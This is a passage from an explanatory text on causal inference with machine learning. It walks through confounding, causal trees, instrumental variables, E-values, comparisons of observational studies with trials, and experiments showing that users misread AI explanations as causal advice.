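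Analysts often respond by dropping people with extreme propensity scores. The estimate then applies only to those who remain, and as Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues (2024) note in *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation*, readers can't tell from a score cutoff who was left out. The analyst should at least describe the excluded people by their recorded features.

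### Who renews a subscription?

In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show what these methods can and can't correct. They simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription business, so the true effects are known. They trained XGBoost to predict renewal from eight features, then used SHAP, a tool based on Shapley values, to divide each prediction among the features. SHAP ranked discounts, ad spending and reported bugs as the three most important.

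| Feature | True effect on renewal | Effect in the predictive model | Reason for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Positive | About right | Independent of everything else |
| Ad spending | None | Positive | Stands in for usage and recent upgrades |
| Sales calls | Positive | Too small | Shares credit with a mediator |
| Discount | Small, positive | Negative | Product need is unmeasured |
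| Bugs reported | None | Positive | Product need is unmeasured |

The model estimates the effect of the regional economy correctly because the simulation draws that feature independently of the other features and of anything hidden. An analyst with real data could check whether this feature is independent of the other recorded features, but would need to know the business to rule out hidden causes.

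Ad spending has no effect on renewal, but it depends on monthly usage and on how recently the customer upgraded, both of which affect renewal. A regularised model tends to give weight to a single feature that summarises two real causes. The result does not look suspicious, so the company might well have bought more advertising. Because usage and upgrades are both in the data, double machine learning can adjust for them, and it finds no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).

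On real data, that p-value would be weak evidence that ads don't work. In the simulation's code, customers with the same usage and upgrade history differ in ad spending by at most about 10%, so the method has little variation from which to estimate an effect and could miss a sizeable one. Unlike the p-value alone, a confidence interval would show this.

Sales calls have a different problem, because each call leads to further interactions with the customer, and the model includes those interactions as a feature. By a rough calculation from the code, one call adds 0.035 to the log-odds of renewal directly, 0.105 through interactions and 0.126 by increasing the customer's need for the product. Holding interactions fixed removes the 0.105, and double machine learning would also remove it if interactions were among the controls. When Dillon and colleagues fitted a model to sales calls alone, its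 curve came much closer to the true effect. That works here because nothing in the simulation influences who gets a call.

Both methods get the sign of the discount effect wrong, because the sales force gives larger discounts to customers who seem to need the product less, and nobody records need. In the code, one unit of need adds 1.26 to the log-odds, while going from no discount to the largest possible one adds 0.175. In the predictive model, discounts appear to drive customers away. Double machine learning also gives a large negative estimate, even with all seven other features as controls. Usage and bug reports carry some information about need, but too little to correct the sign.

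Dillon and colleagues suggest that an analyst who is unsure about a variable should generally control for it, because having too many controls tends to hide real effects, while omitting necessary ones tends to produce spurious effects. This advice is reasonable for variables that precede the feature, but it can fail badly for variables that come after it. In the drug trial described earlier, adjusting for fever on day three made a helpful drug look harmful.

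### Trees that show effects

Double machine learning produces a single, easy-to-read number from two models that may be opaque. But an average effect can hide the fact that a treatment helps some people and harms others. *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) adapts the decision tree to find such differences. Its causal tree splits people into groups with different treatment effects, rather than different outcomes as in an ordinary tree, and each leaf gives the estimated effect for its group.

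Searching for differences tends to exaggerate them. Suppose a drug does nothing, and an analyst estimates its effect in 20 separate groups of patients, each time with a standard error of one day. On average, the group with the largest estimated benefit will show a benefit of about 1.9 days. The 2015 paper therefore uses "honest" trees, in which one part of the data determines the groups and another part estimates the effects. In simulations, this raised the coverage of confidence intervals to the intended level.

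A drawback of honesty is that each stage uses only part of the data. According to *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* (2022), the estimates from shallow honest trees can also fail to approach the true effect for some kinds of people, however large the sample. Averaging many trees into a forest can fix this, but the resulting model is no longer readable.

A causal tree also takes for granted that treated and untreated people within a leaf are comparable. BICauseTree, the method of Ter-Minassian and colleagues, uses the tree to make them comparable. At each step it calculates, for every recorded variable, how far the treated and untreated groups differ:

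|mean among treated − mean among untreated| / √(variance among treated + variance among untreated)

It splits on the variable with the largest imbalance, at the point most strongly associated with treatment, and continues until the groups are similar or too small. It then flags any leaf without overlap and averages the effects in the rest. At the hospital above, 80% of intensive-care patients and 20% of ward patients have severe pneumonia. The imbalance is therefore 0.6/√0.32, or about 1.06. Splitting on severity gives two leaves, with effects of −5 and −20 percentage points, and their average is the correct effect of −12.5 points.

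The researchers tested the method by estimating how being the heavier twin affects the risk of death in the first year, using records of 11,984 pairs of twins with 75 variables. They hid one twin from each pair to imitate observational data. The tree reduced the bias but performed worse than ordinary weighting. It matched weighting only after they fitted a weighting model inside each leaf, which made it less transparent. The tree flagged one leaf of 106 newborns as lacking overlap, and a doctor could see from the tree which babies the estimate doesn't cover.

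The trees were not very stable. The researchers used an index to compare trees from 50 random subsamples, where 1 means identical groupings and about 0 means chance agreement. The index averaged 0.63 for the twins and 0.31 for a smaller dataset. The method also chooses its splits without using the outcome, so it can use up data balancing a variable that affects only who gets treated.

### Copying an opaque model

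Kim and Bastani (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models with Causal Guarantees*, start from an opaque model instead. They train a neural network, which they call the oracle, to predict each person's outcome with and without treatment. They then train a readable model on a dataset in which everyone appears twice, once treated and once untreated, with the oracle's predictions as the outcomes. Treatment is unrelated to every other feature in this dataset, as in a randomised trial, so any confounding in the readable model must come from errors in the oracle's predictions.

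They prove a limit on the error of the effects that the readable model predicts. Rearranged, it is

mean squared error ≤ 8 × gap + 4 × excess

The gap is the mean squared difference between the readable model's predictions and the oracle's, which an analyst can measure on new records. The excess is the oracle's error, beyond unavoidable noise, in predicting both the outcomes people had and those they would have had under the other treatment. Nobody can directly measure the error on the second kind of outcome, so Kim and Bastani bound it using the error on observed outcomes and a measure of how much the network's internal representations of treated and untreated people differ. The bound holds only if there are no unmeasured confounders.

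On a dataset of 747 children with simulated outcomes, training a six-level decision tree to copy the oracle reduced its root mean squared error from 4.31 to 3.67. The oracle's error was 0.93, so the readable tree lost most of what the network had learned. On data about a job training programme, the oracle was no better than some simple models, and an honest tree fitted directly to the data was slightly better at choosing people for the programme than any tree that copied the oracle.

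### Additive models along a causal diagram

Another approach keeps the additive model but changes its inputs. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support*, the June 2026 study in which ordinary models relied on the irrelevant personnel variable, fits a separate model for each variable that has causes in the diagram, using only that variable's direct causes as inputs. To answer a what-if question, the user changes one variable and lets the change carry through to all the variables downstream, as with total dependence in a causal dependence plot.

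The study simulated 8,000 factory batches for training and another 8,000 for testing. It then estimated how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units. The errors below are percentages of total energy use.

| Model | New batches | Every batch set to 300 units |
|---|---|---|
| Additive model, all variables | 0.22% | 10.2% |
| Additive models along the diagram | 0.15% | 0.41% |
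| Linear regression, all variables | 0.74% | 41.5% |
| Linear regressions along the diagram | 9.5% | 6.2% |

This is clearest in the linear regressions, where including all the variables made the model far better at predicting new batches but far worse at predicting the effect of a change. A reader could not tell this from the model's equation, even though the equation was readable.

The advantage was much smaller on four benchmark datasets with more complicated relationships. The what-if errors were 104% to 109% for models that followed the diagram and 112% to 116% for the others. Always predicting zero would score 100% on this measure, so all the models did worse than that. The study didn't test what happens when an arrow in the diagram is wrong.

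### Which variables did the confounding?

Someone reviewing an adjusted estimate may want to know which variables made the adjustment matter. SHAP values for a predictive model don't answer this, because a variable can predict the outcome well without influencing who gets treated. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, a paper from May 2026, address the question directly. For any set S of recorded variables, they define the remaining bias as

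bias(S) = difference between treated and untreated, adjusting only for S − difference adjusting for everything

A variable's score is the change in this bias when the variable joins the set, averaged over all the orders in which the variables could join. The scores add up to the bias of the unadjusted comparison. At the hospital above, intensive care appears to raise the risk of death by 1 point before adjustment and lowers it by 12.5 after, so severity gets the whole 13.5 points. If the records contained two identical measures of severity, each would get 6.75, even though adjusting for either would be enough. A low score therefore doesn't mean a variable is safe to leave out.

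With 17 variables there are 131,072 possible sets, so the method samples them and uses a pretrained network to avoid fitting a new model each time. In simulations with 17 variables, the five true confounders ranked as the top five across ten runs. The researchers also used data from a randomised trial of HIV drugs. When they artificially made treatment depend on patients' characteristics, the method found the variables responsible. With the trial's original random assignment, all the scores were close to zero. In a study of heart catheterisation in intensive care, a measure of how ill patients were on arrival ranked among the main confounders, while the patient's ID number, included as a check, scored almost zero.

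These scores are calculated as if adjusting for all the recorded variables gave the true effect. If one of those variables is a collider, adjusting for it can introduce bias, and the method can count that bias as confounding it removed. The method also can't score a variable that nobody recorded.

The subscription company would face that limit with any of these tools. It could fit a causal tree for large discounts, and its managers could read every split, question the odd ones and see which customers each estimate covers. This inspection can catch coding errors, missing overlap and controls that come after the treatment. But no split could use product need, so discounts would probably still appear to drive customers away in the tree's estimates.

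## When common causes are unmeasured: experiments, natural experiments and bounds

Even without data on product need, the subscription company could learn the effect of discounts by tossing a coin for each customer and giving a discount for heads. Then nothing about the customers, including their need for the product and any causes nobody has thought of, would influence who gets a discount.

### Why randomisation works

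Random assignment removes the arrow from every hidden cause to the feature, so the bias in the omitted-variable formula disappears. In World A of the hospital example, that bias is 1.5. If the hospital assigns extra doses by coin flip, only the true effect of −1 remains, and the hospital doesn't have to measure illness or even suspect that it matters.

Assigning patients by coin flip doesn't make the two groups identical. With 50 patients in each, the groups' average illness typically differs by about 0.2, which shifts the estimated effect by 0.6 days. With 5,000 in each, the typical shift is 0.06 days. Confidence intervals account for this chance error but not for confounding.

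Randomising a treatment protects only the estimate of that treatment's effect from confounding. Researchers in a drug trial usually record age and smoking too, but the coefficients on those features are as open to confounding as in any other dataset.

### A readable rule from randomised data

Researchers can also use trial data to build a readable model of who benefits from a treatment. *Predicting benefit from adjuvant therapy with corticosteroids in community-acquired pneumonia* (Smit, Van Der Zee and colleagues, 2025) pooled records of 3,224 hospital patients from eight trials that randomly assigned corticosteroids or a placebo. Within 30 days, 6.6% of the patients on corticosteroids had died, compared with 8.7% of those on the placebo.

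To find out which patients' lives the drug saves, the researchers fitted a lasso to data from the six older trials. The model had a term for treatment and 20 terms that let the effect of treatment vary with patient characteristics such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and existing diseases. Of those 20, the lasso kept only the term for C-reactive protein (CRP), a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation. The model predicts a benefit for patients whose CRP is above 204 milligrams per litre and none for the rest. The researchers published the model and their plan for testing it before they received the data from the two newest trials.

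| Patients in the two newest trials | Died on placebo | Died on corticosteroids | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP above 204 | 39 of 301 (13.0%) | 20 of 329 (6.1%) | 0.43 (0.25 to 0.76) |
| CRP 204 or below | 49 of 370 (13.2%) | 46 of 355 (13.0%) | 0.98 (0.63 to 1.50) |

If the benefit didn't depend on CRP, chance would produce a gap this large between the two odds ratios about 2.6% of the time.

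The placebo column shows that, without corticosteroids, patients on either side of the threshold died at almost the same rate, so a model of risk could easily have missed this rule. Many doctors had expected the most severely ill patients to benefit most. Smit and colleagues tested that idea with the pneumonia severity index, the five-class score derived from the 14,199 inpatients of the 1990s. The index predicts death well, but the relative benefit didn't differ significantly between its lower and higher classes. More flexible methods, including a causal forest, fitted the older trials better than the lasso but did worse on the new ones.

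The rule isn't settled. An earlier pooled analysis that split patients at a CRP of 188 found no significant difference in benefit between the two groups. When Smit and colleagues adjusted for differences between trials, the difference between their CRP groups weakened, and in two further trials that hadn't met their entry criteria, neither CRP group benefited. They think the best threshold could lie anywhere in a range around 204. Corticosteroids also raised the share of patients with high blood sugar from 12.8% to 24.8% and the share readmitted to hospital from 3.7% to 7.0%.

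Nobody randomised CRP, so the trials show what corticosteroids do for patients with high CRP, but not that CRP itself makes the drug work. CRP may stand in for some other feature of the illness, and the lasso may have dropped a variable that predicted almost as well. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe corticosteroids doesn't need to know whether CRP is the cause, but someone planning to change a patient's CRP does.

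### Instrumental variables

Without a coin, researchers look for something that already acts like one. An instrumental variable Z affects the feature X, affects the outcome Y only through X, and shares no causes with Y. Take the omitted-variable set-up, Y = τX + γU + noise, and the covariance of each side with Z. Because Z is unrelated to both U and the noise, those terms vanish, leaving

τ = Cov(Y,Z) / Cov(X,Z)

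Suppose that in World A some doctors prescribe more than others, and each patient sees whichever doctor is on duty. On average, patients of the doctors who prescribe more receive 0.4 more doses and leave 0.4 days sooner. The effect of a dose is therefore −0.4/0.4 = −1 day, even though the records still don't include illness.

The method fails if the instrument also affects the outcome by another route. Suppose the generous doctors are also cautious about discharge and keep all their patients 0.2 days longer. Their patients then leave only 0.2 days sooner, and the estimate is −0.5 days per dose. If these doctors gave only 0.1 more doses than the others, instead of 0.4, their patients would leave 0.1 days later, and the estimate would be +1. When an instrument barely changes the feature, even a small effect by another route can cause a large error. The data can show that an instrument is weak,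 but they generally can't show that it has no other route to the outcome.

When the effect varies between patients, the estimate applies only to those whose dose depends on which doctor is on duty. It also requires that no patient would get a lower dose from a generous doctor than from a sparing one.

A randomised trial can also need an instrument when some people don't take the treatment they are offered. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, studied trials in which Facebook blocked an advertisement for a randomly chosen group of users. In the typical trial, 77% of the other users saw it. The users who saw it weren't a random selection, but the assignment was random, so it can serve as the instrument. If 1% of the blocked group and 1.077% of the other group bought the product, the advertisement would have raised the purchase rate among those who saw it by 0.077/0.77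 = 0.1 percentage points. This assumes that being in the unblocked group affects purchases only through seeing the advertisement.

### Regression discontinuity

Doctors start many treatments when a measurement crosses a threshold. Suppose a hospital applied the corticosteroid rule strictly. A patient with a CRP of 208 would get the drug and one with a CRP of 200 would not, although the two are otherwise similar. If 12% of patients just below the threshold died and 8% of those just above it did, the drug would have lowered the risk of death by 4 percentage points.

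This is a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that, without the treatment, risk would have changed smoothly across the threshold. The estimate applies to patients near the threshold and is weak evidence about someone with a CRP of 400. If doctors follow the rule loosely, the share of patients on the drug might rise only from 20% to 70% at the threshold. Crossing the threshold is then an instrument for treatment. With that 50-point rise in treatment, a 2-point drop in the death rate implies that the drug lowers the rate by 2/0.5 = 4 points among patients whose treatment depends on which side they fall.

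This kind of comparison is unreliable when people can influence which side of the threshold a patient falls on. A doctor worried about a patient with a CRP of 198 might repeat the test until it came back above 204, which would put sicker patients just over the threshold. Researchers therefore look for an unusual number of cases just above the threshold and check whether age or blood pressure jumps there. The design also fails if crossing the threshold triggers something else, such as a transfer to a better-staffed ward.

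A jump in a readable risk curve, like those Lengerich and colleagues searched for, is a good reason to do a discontinuity study, but it does not replace one. The researcher still has to show that treatment changes at that value, that nothing else changes there, and that the jump remains when the comparison includes only patients close to that value. An additive model fits its curve with the other features held fixed, and some of those features may be results of the treatment. Models built from small trees also produce stepped curves, so the fitting method alone may create a jump.

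### Difference-in-differences

A third design compares changes over time. Suppose trainees on a job programme earned $3,000 a year before it and $6,000 afterwards, while other workers went from $14,000 to $16,000. The difference-in-differences estimate is

($6,000 − $3,000) − ($16,000 − $14,000) = $1,000

Any hidden cause that lowers trainees' earnings by the same amount in both periods cancels out. The key assumption is that, without the programme, trainees' earnings would have risen by the same $2,000 as everyone else's. The estimate is for the people who took the training, and doesn't show what the training would do for the other workers.

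Whether the assumption holds depends on the scale. If trainees' earnings would have grown without training by the same percentage as other workers', rather than by the same number of dollars, they would have reached about $3,430, and the effect would be about $2,570. The assumption can also fail because of why people enrolled. Perhaps the trainees normally earned $5,000 and signed up after a bad year. Without training, they would have recovered the lost $2,000 and also shared in the general rise, reaching $7,000. In that case the programme lowered their earnings by $1,000. Economists call such a temporary fall before enrolment the Ashenfelter dip. Researchers need several years of earlier earnings to detect it.

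### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Often there is no experiment or natural experiment to use, but the data still limit how large the effect can be, though the limits are very wide without further assumptions. In the hospital where doctors sent sicker asthma patients to intensive care, 17% of the 500 patients in intensive care died, compared with 16% of the 500 in ordinary wards. We don't know how many in each group would have died under the other kind of care, so it could be anywhere from none to all of them. If all 1,000 patients had gone to intensive care, between 8.5% and 58.5% could have died, and if all had gone to ordinary wards, between 8% and 58%. Intensive care might therefore have lowered the risk of death by as much as 49.5 percentage points or raised it by as much as 50.5. For a yes-or-no outcome, such bounds always span 100 points and include zero.

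It is usually more helpful to ask how strong hidden confounding would have to be to explain a result away. The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, answers this for a risk ratio (RR), the risk in one group divided by the risk in another:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For an observed risk ratio of 1.5, the E-value is 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5) = 2.37. A hidden cause could produce the whole association if its risk ratios with the treatment and the outcome were both 2.37 after accounting for everything the analyst adjusted for, but not if both were smaller.

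The formula comes from a limit on bias. If the two risk ratios are r and s, a hidden cause can multiply the observed ratio by at most

r × s / (r + s − 1)

The E-value is the value of r and s when they are equal and the limit equals RR. They can also differ. A ratio of 2 with the treatment and 3 with the outcome also gives a limit of 1.5. For example, suppose frailty raises the risk of a fall from 10% to 30%, and everyone who takes a certain drug is frail, as are half of those who don't. Then 30% of the first group and 20% of the second fall, a ratio of 1.5, even though the drug has no effect on falls.

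Analysts should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. If the interval runs from 1.1 to 2.0, the E-value for 1.1 is only 1.43. For a treatment that seems protective, they first invert the ratio, so 0.67 becomes 1.5.

An E-value is just the risk ratio on another scale. It doesn't show which hidden causes exist, so an E-value of 2.37 may be reassuring in a study that already adjusts for severity and worrying in one that doesn't. It also doesn't account for measurement error or selection bias.

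For a linear regression, the omitted-variable formula leads to a similar calculation. Let b be the share of the feature's variance that a hidden cause accounts for, and a the share it accounts for of the outcome's variance that the regression leaves unexplained. (If the model adjusts for other variables, both the feature and the outcome are what remains after that adjustment.) The size of the bias is

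√(a × b / (1 − b)) × SD(residual of the outcome) / SD(feature)

where SD is the standard deviation. In the hospital's regression, the residual has variance 5.5 and the dose has variance 2. A hidden cause with a and b both equal to 0.26 gives a bias of 0.5, enough to reduce the slope to zero. Illness in World A is much stronger, with a = 0.82 and b = 0.5, and gives the full bias of 1.5.

An analyst can compare 26% with what the recorded variables account for. If age is the strongest of these, at 3% on each side, a hidden cause would need to be far stronger than age. This argument is useful when subject knowledge suggests that the data already include the main causes, but weak when an obvious likely cause is missing. The formula that Chernozhukov and colleagues derived for flexible models allows the same kind of calculation after double machine learning. *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment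 Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) develops one for difference-in-differences.

### Outcomes the treatment can't affect

A negative control can sometimes reveal hidden confounding. It is an outcome that the treatment can't have changed but that the suspected hidden causes would affect. If the adjusted analysis finds an "effect" on that outcome, something is wrong with the analysis.

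Suppose the illness in World A is long-standing and also determined how long each patient stayed on a previous visit, before anyone had the drug:

previous stay = 3U + noise

Regressing the previous stay on today's dose gives a slope of 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. Today's dose can't have lengthened an earlier stay, so this slope must be bias. Here it equals the bias in the main estimate, so subtracting it gives the correct effect, 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. This subtraction is a form of difference-in-differences and works only because illness lengthened both stays equally. If the earlier stay had depended on 2U, the slope would have been 1 and the corrected estimate −0.5.

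A negative control is safer to use for detecting confounding than for correcting it. A result near zero is weaker evidence against confounding than it looks, because a hidden cause may affect the real outcome but not the control.

### Job training

Researchers can partly test whether adjustment works in practice by comparing adjusted estimates with the results of trials. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews the most famous comparison, published by the economist Robert LaLonde in 1986. An American programme for people with very poor job prospects had randomly assigned about half of them to a control group and offered the others up to a year of supervised work and training. Among 722 men, training raised 1978 earnings by about $886.

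LaLonde then replaced the control group with men from two national surveys, as an analyst without a trial might have done. Men in the two surveys had earned on average about $14,000 and $19,000 in 1975, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. Seven regression models, including two difference-in-differences models, gave widely varying estimates of the training's effect, many of them large and negative. Tests of how well the models fitted the data did little to show which estimates were close to the experimental result.

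In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion with propensity scores, using a subset of the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record. Imbens and Xu reanalysed that subset with a range of methods, including double machine learning. The trial estimated that training raised these men's earnings by $1,794. Before adjustment, trainees earned $8,497 less than a comparison group drawn from the larger survey, but all the adjusted estimates were positive and several were close to the trial's. After Imbens and Xu removed people who had no counterparts in the other group, the trial's estimate became $1,911 and the adjusted estimates clustered around it.

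With the other survey, removing such people again made the methods agree, but on a negative effect, while the trial gave $306. The estimates were too imprecise for this gap to be statistically significant. Agreement between methods shows that they are measuring the same adjusted difference, which may or may not be the effect.

An analyst with no trial to consult could have detected bias by using 1975 earnings as a negative control, since training couldn't have changed what the men earned before it began. With either survey, every method found a large negative "effect" on 1975 earnings, even in the comparison that closely matched the trial for 1978. Luck may explain much of that match. The match also didn't extend to estimates of the effect for men with particular characteristics, which ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the trial data but from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the survey controls. A causal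 tree fitted to the survey comparison could therefore have divided the men into groups that looked convincing but had the wrong effects.

Imbens and Xu contrast this with a study of how lottery winnings affected winners' earnings in Massachusetts. Winners of large and small prizes differed somewhat, perhaps because some bought more tickets. But the data included six years of earnings before the win, and the study passed its negative-control tests easily.

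### Advertising

Gordon and colleagues tested whether having more data than LaLonde would be enough, using 663 Facebook advertising trials with about 7.9 billion user records. They set aside the blocked users and tried to recover each effect by comparing users who saw the advertisement with eligible users who didn't. They had more than 5,000 features for each user, including Facebook's own forecast of whether the user would respond, and used deep learning for both steps of double machine learning. They also tried propensity score matching.

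The table shows the median lift, which is the percentage increase in an action among users who saw the advertisement.

| Action | Trials | Double machine learning | Propensity matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning did better than matching, but still gave a median lift for late actions nearly five times too high. Its estimate differed significantly from the trial's in three-quarters of the comparisons.

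Gordon and colleagues attribute this to the data, not the method. Facebook runs an auction each time it has space for an advertisement, using up-to-the-minute forecasts of who will respond. People who spend more time online are also more likely both to see the advertisement and to buy. Many of the details that decide an auction are no longer available by the time anyone measures the campaign, so even 5,000 features don't fully explain why one user saw the advertisement and another didn't. Results were better for campaigns aimed at new customers and for those that left more of the eligible users unexposed.

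### Drugs

Studies of medicines have done much better. For the RCT-DUPLICATE project, Wang and Schneeweiss (2023) used American insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials (*Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). They registered each protocol in advance and matched patients on more than 100 characteristics. Their results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the trials, and 66% of their estimates fell inside the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval. These four examples give hazard ratios, and a ratio below 1 favours the drug under test.

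| Trial | Trial result | Claims, before matching | Claims, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER (diabetes) | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| HORIZON-PFT (osteoporosis) | 0.59 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| CAROLINA (diabetes) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| IMPACT (chronic lung disease) | 0.85 | 1.22 | 1.13 |

In the first two cases, matching removed most of the bias. In the last, the adjusted estimate was in the wrong direction, and an analyst would have seen no sign of the error in its interval of 1.04 to 1.23.

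The better record is probably due partly to the choice of comparison. When the trial used a placebo, the researchers usually compared people starting the drug with people starting another drug, rather than with people who took nothing. Two groups of patients who have just begun treatment probably have more in common than trainees and the general public do. The project also selected trials that looked feasible to imitate, so 0.82 is not a reasonable expectation for a typical observational study.

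The closeness of the imitation mattered a great deal. In the 16 cases where the claims could reproduce the trial's design fairly well, the correlation was 0.93, and in the other 16 it was 0.53. The researchers drew this distinction after seeing the results. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023), in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, then found that three features of the trials could account for most of the disagreement beyond chance:

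- Treatment began in hospital, where insurance claims don't record it.
- Participants had to stop some of their usual medicines on joining, so the trial measured the effect of stopping those as well as of starting the new drug.
- The drug took a long time to work, and patients in ordinary care often gave it up sooner than trial participants did.

In the second and third cases, the two studies partly addressed different questions, so adjusting for every confounder wouldn't have made their results agree. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 29 pairs.

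A larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), supports the general pattern. It collected 106 such pairs from 49 studies. The correlation between their estimates was 0.58 overall and 0.83 in the 62 closest imitations. The two kinds of study agreed on average, with a ratio between their estimates of 0.97, but in 17% of pairs the ratio was below 0.70 or above 1.43. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an analysis of 29 earlier reviews, also found little difference on average but extreme differences in 43% of comparisons. Agreement on average therefore does not make a single observational study reliable.

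Wang and colleagues found that studies of patient records agreed less well with trials when a drug's effect was delayed. They also found signs of poorer agreement when the patients differed or the outcome was hard to measure. In two studies, 98.8% of the patients in the records were men, compared with 66% in the trial. But the features in their final model accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in agreement, so nobody can yet predict with much confidence from a study's design whether it will match a trial.

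Most of these researchers also knew the trial's result before they began. In two cases, the RCT-DUPLICATE team finished its analysis before the trial's results came out, and both predictions were close. The team predicted 0.91 for CAROLINA, and the result was 0.98. For a trial of prostate cancer drugs, it predicted 1.35 and the result was 1.28, though the trial's interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79.

Trial results can help researchers check an analysis of observational data. In *Causal Thinking for Decision Making on EHR*, Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2023) used the MIMIC-IV hospital records to study whether adding albumin, a blood protein, to the usual intravenous fluids reduces deaths among patients with sepsis. About 18,400 patients met the study's criteria, and 3,559 of them had received albumin within 24 hours of entering intensive care. Pooled trials had already shown no clear effect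 on deaths within 28 days (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.80 to 1.08).

The adjusted estimates depended on the method. Albumin appeared to save lives with linear models for the treatment and outcome, but appeared to have no effect with random forests and the same confounders. Matching on propensity scores gave implausibly large effects. When the researchers counted albumin given at any time in the first 72 hours, it looked markedly more beneficial, because patients had to survive long enough to receive it. They preferred random forests combined with a doubly robust method or double machine learning, partly on theoretical grounds and partly because their estimates matched the trial results. An analyst studying a treatment that no trial had tested would have had the same conflicting estimates and could have chosen between them only on theoretical grounds.

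## Reporting the result so that readers do not mistake it

Even when an analyst describes a model correctly and chooses a sound adjustment set, readers may take the description as advice about what to change. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a study of how non-experts use AI explanations, one participant saw a feature-importance chart for a health prediction and concluded that "you could target the biggest factors". The researchers call this a causal illusion and suggest that interfaces warn users about it. Later experiments tested how explanations change people's causal beliefs and whether a warning helps.

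### Office plants and salaries

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise Tom, a friend who wants a higher salary. Participants considered nine features one at a time. Some, such as an advanced degree, could plausibly raise Tom's pay. Others, such as owning an office plant, seem irrelevant, and some, such as renting a penthouse, are more likely to result from high pay.

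The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups. The 30 people in the control group heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system used such features and predicted that Tom earns less than £30,000. The other 32 also saw a counterfactual explanation for each feature. For example, they learned that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

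For each feature, everyone then rated from 0 to 100 whether they expected people with the feature to earn more, how confident they were in that answer, and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the feature to try to raise his salary. The recommendation rating was the measure of causal belief. Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 new people, half of whom also read a note about correlation and causation.

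| Recommendation ratings | 93 people | 271 people |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction compared with control | No clear difference (p = 0.74) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Explanation compared with prediction | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p = 0.02) |
| Explanation with note compared with explanation alone | Not tested | Lower (p = 0.01) |
| Explanation with note compared with control with note | Not tested | Higher (p = 0.002) |

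In both experiments, people who saw explanations were more willing to recommend changes than people who saw only a prediction, but the two groups gave similar answers about how well the features predict salary (p = 0.36 and 0.31). The explanations therefore seem to have changed what people would recommend without changing how strong they thought the associations were. In the first experiment, the difference came from seven of the nine features, including the plant. Ratings for the other two, the degree and working in the public or private sector, didn't change significantly, perhaps because they were already high.

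The effect was small. In the first experiment, differences between the groups accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings (η² = 0.03). That figure matches a calculation based on all 837 recommendation ratings, so the tests seem to have treated nine answers from one person as answers from nine people, which would make the p-values too small. The larger experiment found the same pattern, which is reassuring, but it used the same kind of test.

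The note explained that AI systems learn correlations, which need not be causes, and that the explanations describe those correlations. It reduced the ratings to about the level of people who had seen only a prediction. However, the appendix tables of Tešić and Hahn show that the ratings stayed above the control group's, and that the note made no clear difference to people who had seen only a prediction (p = 0.39). Merely learning that an AI system uses a feature may make people think that changing that feature would help.

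A general warning can also make people doubt claims that deserve belief. In *Causal Perception in Question-Answering Systems*, Law, Lo and colleagues (2020) studied a system that answers "why" questions about data. Showing a scatterplot made unreasonable causal claims seem more plausible. A warning that correlation is not causation appeared to make participants less likely to equate the two, but they also seemed more cautious about accepting reasonable causal claims. An analyst with one well-supported effect among 20 associations should therefore label that effect as causal and the rest as associations, instead of putting the same disclaimer on everything.

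Removing counterfactual explanations would also have a drawback. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), they helped people judge which features mattered to a system's decisions better than plain descriptions did.

### Counsellors and college degrees

A field experiment shows how explanations can affect decisions at work. Counsellors at a public employment service in the European Union must assess each newly registered person's risk of staying unemployed for at least a year. For *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) gave 156 counsellors at six job centres risk assessments from an XGBoost model, which they could accept or change. At three of the centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six features that contributed most to the assessment, according to SHAP.

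The model tended to rate college graduates as higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower the assessment for graduates. The researchers examined 5,728 cases that the model rated high-risk. When the explanation included the college degree, the final assessments were about 10 percentage points less accurate than the other differences between the groups would predict (95% interval roughly 5 to 16). Most of the loss in accuracy came from cases where counsellors overrode the model.

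Wan and colleagues attribute this to "causal overattribution", meaning that the counsellors focused on the feature that conflicted with their beliefs and neglected the others. But the experiment measured accuracy and confidence, not causal beliefs, so the counsellors may simply have distrusted a prediction when one of its reasons looked wrong.

The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the researchers assigned explanations to whole job centres. A companion paper, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), explains that technical limitations prevented them from randomising individual counsellors. The 10-point estimate adjusts for differences in the centres' overall accuracy, but not for differences in how they handle graduates. With three centres in each group, such a difference could fairly easily arise by chance.

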